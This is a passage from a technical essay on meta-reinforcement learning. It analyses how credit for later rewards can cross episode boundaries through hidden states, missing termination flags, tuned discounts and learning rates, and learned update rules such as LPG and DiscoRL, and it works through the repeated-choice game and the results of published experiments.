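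On six simulated walking and running tasks, MAML and E-MAML did about equally well, and ProMP beat both. Rothfuss and colleagues interpret the tie as evidence that E-MAML's way of assigning credit is ineffective. But some of these tasks require little exploration. For example, an agent that has to run either forwards or backwards finds out which as soon as it moves. Stadie and colleagues dismiss one of the tasks, a running cheetah, as a weak benchmark that an agent can learn in a few gradient steps from a random start. A tie on such tasks is weak evidence about the effect of giving credit for exploration, and ProMP's lead may come partly from its steadier updates.

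Stadie and colleagues' results are mixed. In Krazy World, E-MAML improved faster than MAML, but MAML eventually reached a similar score. In the mazes, MAML typically learned only to avoid hitting walls, while E-MAML sporadically solved some mazes. The researchers had expected the added term to make agents explore more, and E-MAML agents did check more kinds of square in Krazy World. However, a faster learner may do this simply because it moves around better, and the researchers write that the validity of their interpretation "remains an open question".

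Credit for exploring may also have little effect if the same weights must be used both to explore and to reach the goal. In *MAME*, Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019) describe a goal hidden in a half-circle. The best early policy searches the whole region, while the best later policy goes directly to the goal, and one or two gradient steps may not be enough to turn the first into the second. They therefore train a separate exploration policy, as Norman and Clune later did. They also change the inner step so that it adjusts a small set of shared parameters to improve a network's predictions about the task, such as its rewards or the next state. The agent could then learn from visiting a place where the network predicted a reward and finding none. The exploration policy still gets its credit from the return after adaptation.

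### How accurate the credit is

Later work found that errors of this kind are common. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) put several methods, including MAML and discount tuning, into one framework and identified two sources of error.

One problem is the faulty second derivative, which gets worse when the inner loop takes several steps, since each step multiplies the error of the last. A method that tunes a discount over one inner step avoids this problem because the discount doesn't affect the probabilities of the recorded actions. In a small test where the outer loop learned an extra reward signal, automatic differentiation and LVC did about equally well with one inner step. With five steps, the gradient from automatic differentiation had little correlation with the true gradient, while LVC's remained fairly accurate.

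The other source of error is sampling noise in the inner step. Suppose performance is 1 − (x − 1)² for an adapted weight x, and noisy steps land on 0.5 or 1.5 equally often. The average weight is 1, which would give a performance of 1, but the average performance is 0.75. The gradient at the average weight can likewise differ from the average gradient. This error shrinks as the inner loop learns from more episodes.

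Whether it is an error depends on the intended objective. Liu and colleagues compare everything with an exact inner step. The double integral above averages over the noisy steps the agent actually takes, so it includes the 0.75. That average seems more relevant for an agent that will have to adapt from a handful of episodes once it is in use.

### Four cases for a recurrent agent

The same split applies to an agent that adapts through its hidden state. Its policy gradient is a sum over steps k,

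$$\sum_k G_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k,h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the hidden state. Later rewards reach an early action through $G_k$ and earlier memory-writing through $h_k$. A designer can end either connection at the episode boundary and leave the other alone.

| Memory at the boundary | Return | Later credit for early actions | Later credit for what the agent stored |
|---|---|---|---|
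| Kept | Summed over the trial | Yes | Yes, if the gradient crosses the boundary |
| Kept | Cut at the boundary | No | Yes, if the gradient crosses the boundary |
| Wiped | Summed over the trial | Yes, but only noise unless something else carries over | No |
| Wiped | Cut at the boundary | No | No |

RL² is an example of the first case. In the third case, an agent that works in a persistent code base can still get real credit for changing the code, even though it remembers nothing.

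The second case is easy to mistake for per-episode myopia because the agent's first-episode actions get no credit for rewards in the second episode, so it doesn't learn to explore for the second episode's benefit. But the gradient from the second episode still flows back through the hidden state, so the agent learns to store useful information about whatever it happens to observe in the first.

Storing facts for the next episode can also lower reward in the current one, because the hidden state has limited room. If this lowers reward by 1 point now and raises it by 3 later, the pathwise term trains the network to do it. So a design that cuts only the return can still train the agent to give up a little present reward for later reward, but only through its internal computations, not by choosing actions for their later effects.

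Designers can also close this route by blocking the gradient at the episode boundary while letting the hidden state through. Truncated backpropagation blocks the gradient at regular intervals, which may not line up with the episodes. Suppose episodes last 50 steps and the algorithm cuts the gradient after every 20. The segment from step 41 to step 60 then contains an episode boundary. Storing information at step 45 gets credit if the agent uses it at step 55, but storing it at step 30 doesn't. Shorter segments reduce this credit across episodes but don't eliminate it.

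### Value estimates that reach past the end

The return can also cross a boundary by accident. Many algorithms don't wait to see all the rewards that follow an action. They train a value function V, which estimates the return from a given state, and replace the rest of the return with that estimate, which researchers call bootstrapping. With a termination flag f that is 1 at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise, the target for an action is

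$$r+\gamma\,(1-f)\,V(s')$$

where s′ is the next state. The factor 1 − f removes the estimate on the last step, when nothing should follow.

If a programmer forgets this factor, or stores episodes end to end without marking where they stop, s′ is the first state of the next episode. In the repeated-choice game with one-step episodes and γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1/2 less than defecting when the factor is included. Without the factor, each action is also credited with 0.9 times the value of the state it leads to. The state after cooperating is worth 1 more than the state after defecting, so cooperating comes out ahead by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

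The leak depends on what the value function can observe. If it observed as little as Krueger and colleagues' learners, it would give the same estimate after either move, so the missing flag would add the same amount to both. The missing flag matters when the value function can detect the carry-over, either in the environment or in a hidden state that survives the boundary.

If credit leaks across one episode boundary, it can leak across many. The value estimate for the start of the second episode includes the estimate for the start of the third, and so on, so only the discount limits how far into the future the objective extends. Omitting the factor that zeroes the next value estimate at a boundary can therefore turn a per-episode objective into one that covers the learner's whole lifetime. A value function used only as a baseline doesn't have this effect, because it subtracts the same amount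 whichever action the agent takes.

Some programmers bootstrap past the end of an episode on purpose. A simulated walking robot may stop after 1,000 steps only because the designers had to set a limit. If the training target counted no reward after that point, the robot would learn that nothing after step 1,000 matters, and it might throw itself forward at the last moment. Designers therefore often add the estimated value of the robot's final state to the target. When the simulator then resets, this rewards the robot for preparing for steps that never happen. But on a real robot that starts each run where the last one ended, the same code gives each run credit for rewards in the next.

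In RL², the network receives the episode-termination flag as an input, but the return still includes rewards from later episodes. The flag alone therefore doesn't determine whether an earlier episode gets credit for a later one.

### Preparing for later tokens

Carlsmith's example of a language model that learns to predict one token at a time is a large-scale version of the second case in the table. The model gets a separate score, the loss, for each prediction, and its predictions don't change the training text, so there are no actions to credit. But the transformer, the network design behind most such models, lets the model use the internal numbers it computed at earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The return ends at each token, but the gradient of a later token's loss still flows back through this memory to the computation at earlier tokens.

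Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a double sum,

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position j and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j greater than i train the model to compute things at one token that help at later ones, which they call pre-caching. Models might also help later tokens without any such training, if the features that predict the next token happen to be useful afterwards. Wu and colleagues call these breadcrumbs. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models with the terms for j > i removed.

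The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x. With probability p, the right answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is the current x. Computing sin(10x) for the current number therefore helps only with later answers. With p = 0.3, ordinary models reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic models 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary models computed the sines in advance even with p = 0.01, when a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed.

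On real text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs provided most of the benefit of context.

Another measurement by Wu and colleagues approximates how much a model's next-token prediction suffers when training also rewards it for helping later predictions. They trained a model only to predict the next token, while giving it access to a frozen ordinary model's activations at earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that ordinary training raises the loss at each token by about 0.02 in order to help later ones.

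The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the comparison started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so myopic training had to undo existing preparation. The gap may have grown simply because larger models had more preparation to undo.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in very small models trained on children's stories, 3.29 against 2.53. The myopic models represented simple grammar about as well as the others, so they probably lacked something more complex. The size of the gap evidently depends heavily on the model and the text.

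Later losses can also affect earlier computation in a third way, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful late in a text, training strengthens the weights that compute it, so the model also computes it earlier, whether or not it helps there. In models that predict legal moves in the board game Othello, this effect and pre-caching together explained why the models kept track of squares that didn't matter for the next move. Recurrent agents also share weights across time, so an update from the second episode can change behaviour in the first, even if the designers have cut both the return and the gradient at the boundary. That change is a side effect, and training doesn't favour it for its influence on later reward.

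For the same reason, finding information about the future inside a network doesn't show that training rewarded the network for preparing. Rofin and colleagues examined which internal features of Google's Gemma 2 best predicted tokens further ahead. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that mainly affected the next one. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, although they could examine only the finished model, not its training.

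If predicting the next token and storing information for later ones compete for the same internal numbers, separating the two jobs should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, added an extra step after each token to make the prediction, so that the original step could specialise in storing information for later. The model soon discarded the extra step's internal numbers. In their largest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra computation but without the separation reached 2.410, so most of the gain came from the added computation and about 0.02 came from separating the two jobs. The control did worse than the separated model at all five model sizes, which supports the idea that preparing for later tokens makes the current prediction slightly worse.

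When a model writes its own text and learns from reward, its tokens are actions, so the score-function gradient can also give them credit. Suppose the model writes a reflection after one attempt and reads it as plain text in the next. Backpropagation can't carry credit from the second attempt to the choice of words, because the model sampled them. The reflection gets credit only if the designers count the later reward towards it, as Jiang and colleagues did. For an agent whose only memory is text, cutting the return at the episode boundary therefore removes later credit for writing useful notes as well as for exploring.

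## Tuning discounts and learning rates from later performance

A designer who wants an agent to ignore later rewards in the repeated-choice game can set its discount to 0, but this works only while the discount stays at 0. Some training systems change the discount during training according to how well the agent performs afterwards. Such a system needs only one learner and one task, and it copies no weights. Its outer loop controls a few numbers, such as the discount and the learning rate, but these numbers determine which later rewards the inner loop counts.

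### Adjusting a discount by its derivative

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the discount γ of a working agent in rounds:

1. The inner loop updates the agent's weights from θ to θ′ on one sample of experience, using returns computed with γ.
2. The outer loop scores θ′ on a later sample, using returns computed with a separate, fixed discount γ′.
3. It calculates how a slightly higher γ in step 1 would have changed θ′, and how that would have changed the score.
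4. It moves γ in the direction that would have raised the score.

If J′ is the score, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{dJ'}{d\gamma}=\frac{\partial J'}{\partial\theta'}\cdot\frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}$$

The factor ∂J′/∂θ′ is the direction to move the weights to improve performance on the later sample. The factor dθ′/dγ is the direction a higher discount would have moved them. If their dot product is positive, the update raises γ.

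The discount also affected earlier updates, and those helped to produce θ. If f is the change that one update makes, the full derivative is

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}=\left(I+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)\frac{d\theta}{d\gamma}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\gamma}$$

The matrix ∂f/∂θ has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a neural network. Xu and colleagues therefore keep a decaying trace,

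$$z'=\mu z+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\gamma}$$

and use it in place of dθ′/dγ. With a decay μ of 0.9, an update from ten rounds ago counts for about 35% as much as the latest one. With μ = 0, only the latest update counts, and this is the value they used in their main experiments.

The outer loop scores the agent with a fixed reference discount, γ′. If it used γ instead, it could improve the score just by changing how rewards are weighted. For example, in a game where every reward is positive, a higher γ raises every return even if the agent plays no better.

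In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they let a small network choose a discount for each state. When they trained the network to reduce the error in the agent's own value predictions, the discounts became almost the same in every state. A version that checked the error on held-out data gave an average discount of 0.900, the lowest value allowed, in all three reported environments. A low discount makes the prediction target depend less on uncertain later values, so the error can fall without the agent learning anything useful. To fix this, they compared the agent's predictions with returns computed using a separate reference discount. In some experiments, this reference slowly follows the average of the learned discounts, so a designer couldn't count on it to hold the agent to a chosen horizon.

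Xu and colleagues recommend a reference that is a good proxy for what the designer wants. In a footnote they add that it could be "longer-sighted than the original problem, perhaps spanning over many episodes". They didn't try this. In most programs a higher discount alone wouldn't achieve it, because the returns in the test would also have to continue past the termination signal. In the repeated-choice game, only the discount separates one move from the next, so changing it is enough.

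### Three ways to judge a discount

In that game, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. If p is the agent's probability of cooperating and η its learning rate, the average policy gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\gamma-\tfrac12\right)$$

where a higher θ means more cooperation. The agent learns to cooperate if γ is above 1/2 and to defect if it is below. Xu and colleagues didn't study this game, but their formulas and the payoffs are enough to work out what an outer loop would do to γ.

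Raising γ always moves θ′ towards cooperation, by ηp(1 − p) per unit of γ. Whether the outer loop raises it therefore depends on whether the test favours cooperation. For small updates, the meta-gradient is

$$\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\left(\gamma'-\tfrac12\right)$$

With a reference discount of 0, this is negative (about −0.031 at p = 1/2 and η = 1), so the outer loop lowers γ. An agent that starts with a discount of 0 keeps it and defects. The test may start in a state that the agent's cooperation improved, but the policy gradient treats that state as fixed, so on average the inherited point doesn't affect the direction of the update. A longer trace captures more of how γ shaped the weights, but it doesn't change this result, because cooperation still loses 1/2 on the test.

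This protection is weaker if γ starts high. If it starts at 0.9, the inner loop immediately begins training the agent to cooperate. By the time the agent cooperates 99% of the time, the factor p²(1 − p)² is about 640 times smaller than at 50%, so the outer loop has almost stopped changing γ.

With a reference discount of 0.9, the meta-gradient at p = 1/2 is +0.025. The outer loop therefore raises γ, so the designer's choice of 0 sets only its starting value. Once γ passes 1/2, the agent learns to cooperate. Xu and colleagues keep the discount between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both ends, so a discount that starts near 0 would rise slowly at first.

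An outer loop can also judge discounts without any derivative, by running the agent with each one and comparing the rewards it actually receives. A steady cooperator averages 0 per step and a steady defector −1/2, so the comparison favours discounts above 1/2. As in population-based training, this is true even if each score covers a single step, because the expected reward, q − p/2 − 1/2, also depends on the probability q that the agent cooperated on the previous step. It changes with the discount at the rate

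$$\frac{dq}{d\gamma}-\frac12\,\frac{dp}{d\gamma}$$

A meta-gradient with a reference of 0 contains only the term with p, while a comparison of realised rewards contains both the term with p and the term with q. Once the agent's behaviour has settled, q equals p, and the sum of the two terms is positive.

The inherited state can change which discount scores better within two moves. Suppose two copies of an agent cooperate half the time, and each makes one average update with a learning rate of 1. A discount of 0.9 raises one copy's cooperation rate to 52.5%, and a discount of 0 lowers the other's to 46.9%. If both then stop learning, the copy with discount 0 does better on the next move, averaging −0.234 against −0.263, because both inherit the same earlier behaviour. One move later, each inherits its own new behaviour, and the copy with discount 0.9 moves ahead, averaging −0.238 against −0.266.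 It stays ahead on later moves.

| How the outer loop judges the discount | What happens to a discount of 0 | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient, reference 0 | It stays at 0 | Defecting |
| Meta-gradient, reference above 1/2 | It rises past 1/2 | Cooperating |
| Realised reward of settled agents | A discount above 1/2 replaces it | Cooperating |

The threshold of 1/2 is specific to this game. A behaviour that lowers reward by c now and raises it by b after k steps increases the discounted return when γᵏ is above c/b. If the behaviour loses 1 point now and gains 10 at the next step, a discount just over 0.1 is enough. Capping the discount at 0.4 would therefore block cooperation in this game but not that behaviour.

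Researchers often tune settings by comparing realised reward because not every setting has a derivative. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) notes that meta-gradients can't tune choices such as which optimiser to use. Xu and colleagues also chose their reference discount by comparing scores, training agents with four fixed discounts and finding that 0.995 did best. That was safe because each video game restarts, so no agent could inherit a game made easier by earlier play. On a news site with the same readers throughout, the same search would compare recommenders on audiences they had already changed. AdaGamma's developers compared it with an ordinary agent for four weeks in a live recommender system at the Chinese company JD Logistics. Anyone who picked a discount from such a trial would also be counting the effects of the first three weeks on the fourth.

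### The bootstrapping parameter

Xu and colleagues also tuned a number called λ, which controls how far the return relies on rewards the agent really received and how far on its value estimates. The return g from one step onward is

$$g=r+\gamma(1-\lambda)\,V(s')+\gamma\lambda\,g'$$

where r is the reward, V(s′) the estimated value of the next state and g′ the return from the next step. With λ = 1, the return uses only real rewards, as in REINFORCE. With λ = 0, it replaces everything after the first reward with an estimate.

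In the repeated-choice game, a value function that observes as little as the agent gives no credit for cooperating. The benefit of cooperating reaches the update only through g′, so the agent learns to cooperate when γλ is above 1/2. With γ at 0.9, it defects at λ = 0.5 and cooperates at λ = 0.6. An outer loop that controls only λ could therefore restore cooperation even if the designer had relied on value estimates to hide its benefit. If the value function could observe the previous move, λ would make no difference on average, and the threshold would again be γ = 1/2.

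### What the experiments measured

The 2018 experiments covered 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training on each. A score of 100% means human level. The table gives median scores across the games, with play starting from positions that humans had reached.

| Fixed or reference discount | Nothing tuned | γ tuned | γ and λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144.4% | 233.2% | 221.6% |
| 0.995 | 211.9% | 267.9% | 292.9% |

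Much of the gain over the original agent came from choosing a discount of 0.995 by hand. When games started in the usual way, tuning γ with 0.995 as the reference raised the median score only from 257.1% to 275.5%. Tuning also depended on giving the network the current discount as an input. Without this input, an agent with a tuned discount scored 183%, below the agent with a fixed one, because its value estimates had to keep adjusting as the return changed.

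*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to tune six settings at once, and about 20 in STACX, a version with additional training losses. STACX raised the median Atari score from 243% to 364%. The discount that governed the agent's behaviour converged to the reference value, 0.995, while the discounts of the additional losses often settled lower. From the derivation above, we would expect a pull towards the reference's side of a threshold. The convergence to 0.995 is only weak evidence of that pull, because the discount started close by, at about 0.99.

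These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the technique is still in use. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same chain rule to a coefficient in an agent that learns from recorded data. The Atari experiments show that an outer loop can change a discount during training and that the agent's behaviour improves as a result. They could not show an agent giving up reward in one game to do better in the next, because the games restart and returns stop at the end of each game.

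An outer loop may also change a discount for reasons unrelated to how far ahead the agent should look. In one of Xu and colleagues' small examples, steps with a reliable reward of 0.1 alternate with steps whose rewards are random noise. The outer loop learned a high discount for the reliable steps and a low one for the noisy steps, where cutting off the return keeps noise out of the estimate. So a rising discount alone doesn't show that an outer loop has found a worthwhile sacrifice.

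### Freezing a policy with the learning rate

Suppose the discount stays at 0 and the outer loop can tune only the learning rate, η. The inner loop then always pushes the agent towards defection. If the outer loop evaluates the agent with a reference discount of 0.9, each update lowers the agent's score, so the outer loop reduces η. The best it can do is bring η close to 0, which effectively stops the learning. An agent that already cooperates then keeps cooperating, even though the rewards counted by its inner loop all favour defecting.

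We can calculate how long a cooperative policy lasts by adding up the average updates. With a learning rate of η, an agent that cooperates 90% of the time takes about 27/η steps to fall to 50%. That is about 27 steps with a learning rate of 1, 2,700 with 0.01, and 270,000 with 0.0001.

Setting the learning rate to 0 preserves the agent's current policy, so it can't create cooperation. Cooperation can still arise by chance. When the agent defects twice in a row, it receives −1/2, and without a baseline the update makes defecting less likely. With a high learning rate, a run of these updates can make the agent mostly cooperate, even though the average update favours defecting. An outer loop that compares realised rewards could keep the rate high while the agent defects and cut it once the agent cooperates.

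Whether a gradient method credits the learning rate for such effects depends on which derivatives it includes. *Metatrace Actor-Critic* (Young, Wang and Taylor, 2018) tunes the learning rate of an agent that learns after every step. Its objective covers all time steps, and its trace tracks how the learning rate has changed the weights so far. But the method leaves out how the weights affect the agent's actions and, through them, the data for later updates. The paper leaves open how to include this effect and how much it would matter. In the repeated-choice game, including it would credit a low learning rate for the better states that an agent reaches by continuing to cooperate. As with MAML's faulty derivative, a more accurate calculation could reveal an incentive that the simpler one omitted.

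### Short-horizon bias

A designer could score each setting only a few updates after changing it, to keep the outer loop's credit window short. But this leads to poor tuning, as Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*.

They analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly, the noisy quadratic. A learner adjusts many parameters, and the loss for each is

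$$\tfrac12\,h\,(\theta-c)^2$$

where h is the steepness of the loss in that direction. The position c of the minimum varies at random from one batch of data to the next, around a true value of 0. In their main example, c has a variance of 1/h. If e = h·E[θ²] measures the expected error in one direction, an update with learning rate η changes it to

$$e'=(1-\eta h)^2\,e+\eta^2h^2$$

The first term is progress towards the minimum and the second is noise. A high learning rate adds a lot of noise in steep directions, while a low one makes hardly any progress in shallow directions.

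Take one steep direction, with h = 1 and an error of 1, and one shallow direction, with h = 0.01 and an error of 5. A cautious learner uses a rate of 0.1 throughout. A bold one uses a rate of 1 for 190 updates and then 0.1 for the last ten. Their total errors follow from the formula:

| Schedule | After 5 updates | After 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.33 | 3.40 |
| Bold | 5.52 | 0.28 |

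An outer loop that evaluates schedules over five updates selects the cautious one, which ends with about twelve times the error. Its low learning rate quickly reduces noise along the steep direction, which improves the score, but it makes almost no progress along the shallow one.

Wu and colleagues compared schedules for the learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries part of each update over into the next) on a problem with 1,000 directions and 250 updates. The best schedule they found for the whole run ended with a loss of 4.25. Choosing the settings at each update that gave the lowest loss one step later ended with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed settings. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, they compared a schedule tuned for 100 steps with one tuned for 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the first gave a training loss over a thousand times higher,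 though the difference in classification errors was smaller. When Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, it fell to very small values whatever its starting point.

Their bias needs both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions. If either is missing, looking one step ahead is optimal in the quadratic problem. That result covers only learning rates and momentum, and a short look-ahead can bias other settings even without noise. *Less is More* (2026) describes a learner with one parameter θ that trains on a mixture of two sources. The first source's loss is lowest at θ = 0, the correct value, and the second's at θ = 1. If θ starts at −10, the second source pulls it upwards slightly harder (11 against 10), so an outer loop that looks one step ahead gives that source more weight. A longer look-ahead lets the outer loop take into account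 where training on each source ends up.

Short-horizon bias drives the learning rate towards 0, and a rate near 0 stops the inner loop from removing a cooperative policy. A designer who shortens the look-ahead to prevent far-sighted behaviour may therefore preserve it. Because this bias alone drives the rate towards 0, a falling rate doesn't show that an outer loop is protecting cooperation.

*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) calls a meta-gradient "myopic" if it follows a setting's effect on the weights for only one update. The term causes confusion because it doesn't describe which rewards count in the test. With a reference discount of 0.995, such a meta-gradient still counts rewards hundreds of steps later, and it favours cooperation in the repeated-choice game.

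### Looking further ahead without tracing every update

Following derivatives through thousands of updates takes too much memory and computation, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to look further ahead. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner make a few more updates and uses the result as a target. The outer loop then adjusts the settings so that the learner would have come closer to the target sooner. It treats the target as fixed, so it doesn't need to follow derivatives through the additional updates.

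On the Atari games, this reached a median of about 610%, compared with about 350% for their version of STACX. By their estimate, about 30% of the gain came from the longer look-ahead and the rest from better-behaved gradients. They also tested both methods in a small world without episodes, where the rewards of two objects swap every 100,000 steps and the outer loop tunes how much the agent explores. A longer look-ahead helped the new method there but had no clear benefit for the standard meta-gradient. Too long a look-ahead made adaptation slow again.

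The method weakens the protection that a reference discount of 0 gives in the repeated-choice game. To build a target with L additional updates, the learner makes L − 1 of them with its current discount γ and only the last with the reference. If the updates are small and equal in size, the target lies on the cooperative side of the present policy when

$$(L-1)\left(\gamma-\tfrac12\right)>\tfrac12$$

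With L = 4, as in the best Atari run, that happens when γ is above 2/3. An agent whose discount starts at 0.9 would get a target that cooperates more, and the outer loop would raise γ further, even though the reference discount is 0. If γ starts at 0, every target favours defecting and the discount stays low. Flennerhag and colleagues didn't run this case, but they found that learning can go wrong when all L updates use the tuned settings, and they conclude that the target needs some grounding in the ordinary objective. One grounded update in four may not be enough if the reference is meant to keep an agent myopic.

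Long look-ahead is also still difficult for learned optimisers. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that exposing them to very long runs early in their training risks instability.

### How much a few numbers can encode

A few settings hold far less information than the weights that population-based training copies. At 32 bits per number, about 20 settings take up about 640 bits, while a million weights take up 32 million.

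A discount therefore can't encode a plan for driving away a news site's erratic readers. It can only make later clicks count, and the inner loop has to learn through ordinary training which articles drive those readers away. Copying weights, by contrast, can preserve a habit that one recommender picked up by chance, even if the inner loop assigns it no credit. But a setting that holds little information can still have a large effect on behaviour. Moving the discount from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses what the agent learns in the repeated-choice game, with gradient descent producing all the details of the new behaviour. If the discount is fixed at 0 and the outer loop can tune only the learning rate, it can preserve far-sighted behaviour only after that behaviour has arisen some other way.

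Settings also hold more information when there are more of them or when they change during training. Young and colleagues tested a version of Metatrace with a separate learning rate for every weight. An outer loop that controls each rate could freeze the weights that produce one learned behavior and let the others keep learning, which is closer to selecting the weights directly.

State-dependent discounts, as in AdaGamma, let the outer loop control where credit stops. A discount of 0 in one state cuts off the return there, as an episode boundary would, and a discount near 1 lets credit through. AdaGamma keeps its discounts between 0.900 and 0.999 and still cuts returns at the real termination signal, so it can weaken credit in places but can't remove a boundary. Some programs represent the end of an episode as a discount of 0 at that step. If the outer loop could tune that discount, it could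 raise it above 0 and let credit cross the boundary.

In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) replaced the discount and λ with a neural network that takes a stretch of experience as input and outputs the target for the inner update. They tested it on a game in which a paddle must catch a falling pellet. The inner loop received only three steps of experience at a time, too few to play perfectly by looking ahead, while the outer loop scored the agent on the full return. The agent still learned to catch the pellet every time. The learned target carried credit beyond those three steps by using predictions of what would happen after them.

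## Learned optimizers and learned reinforcement-learning rules

An outer loop can train the update formula itself instead of only tuning a few settings. The designer then no longer decides how later rewards affect earlier behaviour. Whether such a formula rewards an agent for shaping its later inputs depends on where the formula's training data come from and how the outer loop scores the results.

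### Learned optimizers

An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the learning rate. A learned optimizer instead computes the weight changes with a small neural network.

One example is OPEN, which *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares with other learned algorithms. OPEN handles each weight separately. Its inputs include the weight's value, its current gradient and several running averages of its past gradients. OPEN also receives the weight's depth in the network, a measure of whether the neuron that the weight feeds has become inactive, and how far training has progressed.

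The outer loop uses the optimizer in many training runs, scores each run, and adjusts the optimizer so that future runs score better. The score can be the sum of the losses over the run or just the final loss. An optimizer that produces losses of 5, 4, 3 and 3 over four updates has a lower sum than one that produces 6, 6, 5 and 1 (15 against 18), but a higher final loss (3 against 1).

More generally, suppose a change to the optimizer raises the loss by c at one update and lowers it by b at each of the m remaining updates. Training on the summed loss rewards the change only if mb is greater than c, whereas training on the final loss rewards it whenever b is positive, however large c is. Scoring only the end of a run therefore doesn't limit how much performance the learner can sacrifice earlier in the run, as with E-MAML's early episodes.

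### Why a fixed dataset leaves nothing to shape

Either score can span a whole training run, so the credit window may cover many thousands of updates. That alone doesn't reward a learner for shaping its inputs. Suppose a network learns to recognise animals from a million labelled photographs, which the program shuffles with a random number generator. Batch 500 contains the same photographs whatever the network learned from the first 499. If $x_t$ is batch t and $\theta_t$ the weights at that point, then

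$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_t)=P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The optimizer can still trade a higher loss now for a lower one later, for instance by taking large steps early on. But its updates affect the loss on later batches only through the network's weights. They don't make the photographs easier, so there is no carry-over, however long the credit window is.

The optimizer's inputs are gradients, which depend on its earlier updates. But it affects those gradients only by changing the weights, which is what it is meant to do. Its updates don't change the photographs and labels used to compute the loss.

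The argument fails once the learner's behaviour affects which data come next. For example, a news site's recommendations influence its readers the next day. A learner can also affect its later data when a curriculum picks training examples to suit its progress. Suppose a program moves a learner on to harder exercises once it gets 80% of the easy ones right. At 79%, the learner gets 21% of the easy exercises wrong, but it might get 50% of the harder ones wrong for a long time. An outer loop that sums training errors could then favour an optimizer that keeps the learner just below 80%. Scoring the learner on a fixed set of test exercises would remove this incentive, because holding the learner back would not make the test easier.

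In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy determines which states it visits, so every weight update changes the next batch of data, even if the environment resets after each episode. OPEN trains reinforcement learning agents, so the fixed-dataset argument doesn't apply to it.

### LPG, a learned update rule

OPEN still receives gradients from a loss that people designed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaced that loss with LPG (Learned Policy Gradient), a recurrent network that processes 20 steps of an agent's experience in reverse order. At each step, LPG receives the reward, a termination flag, the discount, the probability the agent had given to its action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states.

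At each step, LPG outputs a number that replaces the return in REINFORCE and a target for the agent's predictions. These predictions are 30 numbers with no meaning assigned in advance, so LPG has to learn both what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions. It learned something much like a value function. From the 30 numbers, a small network could recover the true values of states almost as accurately as from a standard method's value estimates.

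The outer loop trained LPG only on small grid worlds and chains of states, but agents trained with the finished rule also learned to play many Atari games. The stated objective was the agent's return at the end of its lifetime, which lasted 1 to 30 million steps, or roughly 800 to 23,000 updates of 1,280 steps each. Because of memory limits, the meta-gradient was computed through only five updates at a time.

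Like MAML's usual estimator, the meta-gradient formula treats the data the agent collected during those five updates as fixed, so LPG gets no direct credit for making the agent explore.

LPG's update rule has an episode boundary built in. The network runs backwards in time, and its hidden state resets at every termination flag, so rewards in the next episode cannot influence its output for actions in the current one. The reset is meant to help LPG generalise by making it less able to exploit patterns specific to the training environments.

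LPG may still have a small gap at the episode boundary. At every step, including the last, it receives the agent's prediction for the next state. If the program uses the first state of the next episode as the next state at the last step, the prediction could carry credit back across the boundary, as a value estimate would without its termination factor. LPG would then have to learn to ignore that prediction when the termination flag is set.

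### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) greatly enlarged this approach in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. Their system, DiscoRL, works as follows:

1. Many agents train in parallel, each in its own game. Each agent outputs a policy and a set of predictions, some with no meaning assigned in advance.
2. A single rule network processes their experience, including rewards and termination flags, and produces targets for each agent's policy and predictions.
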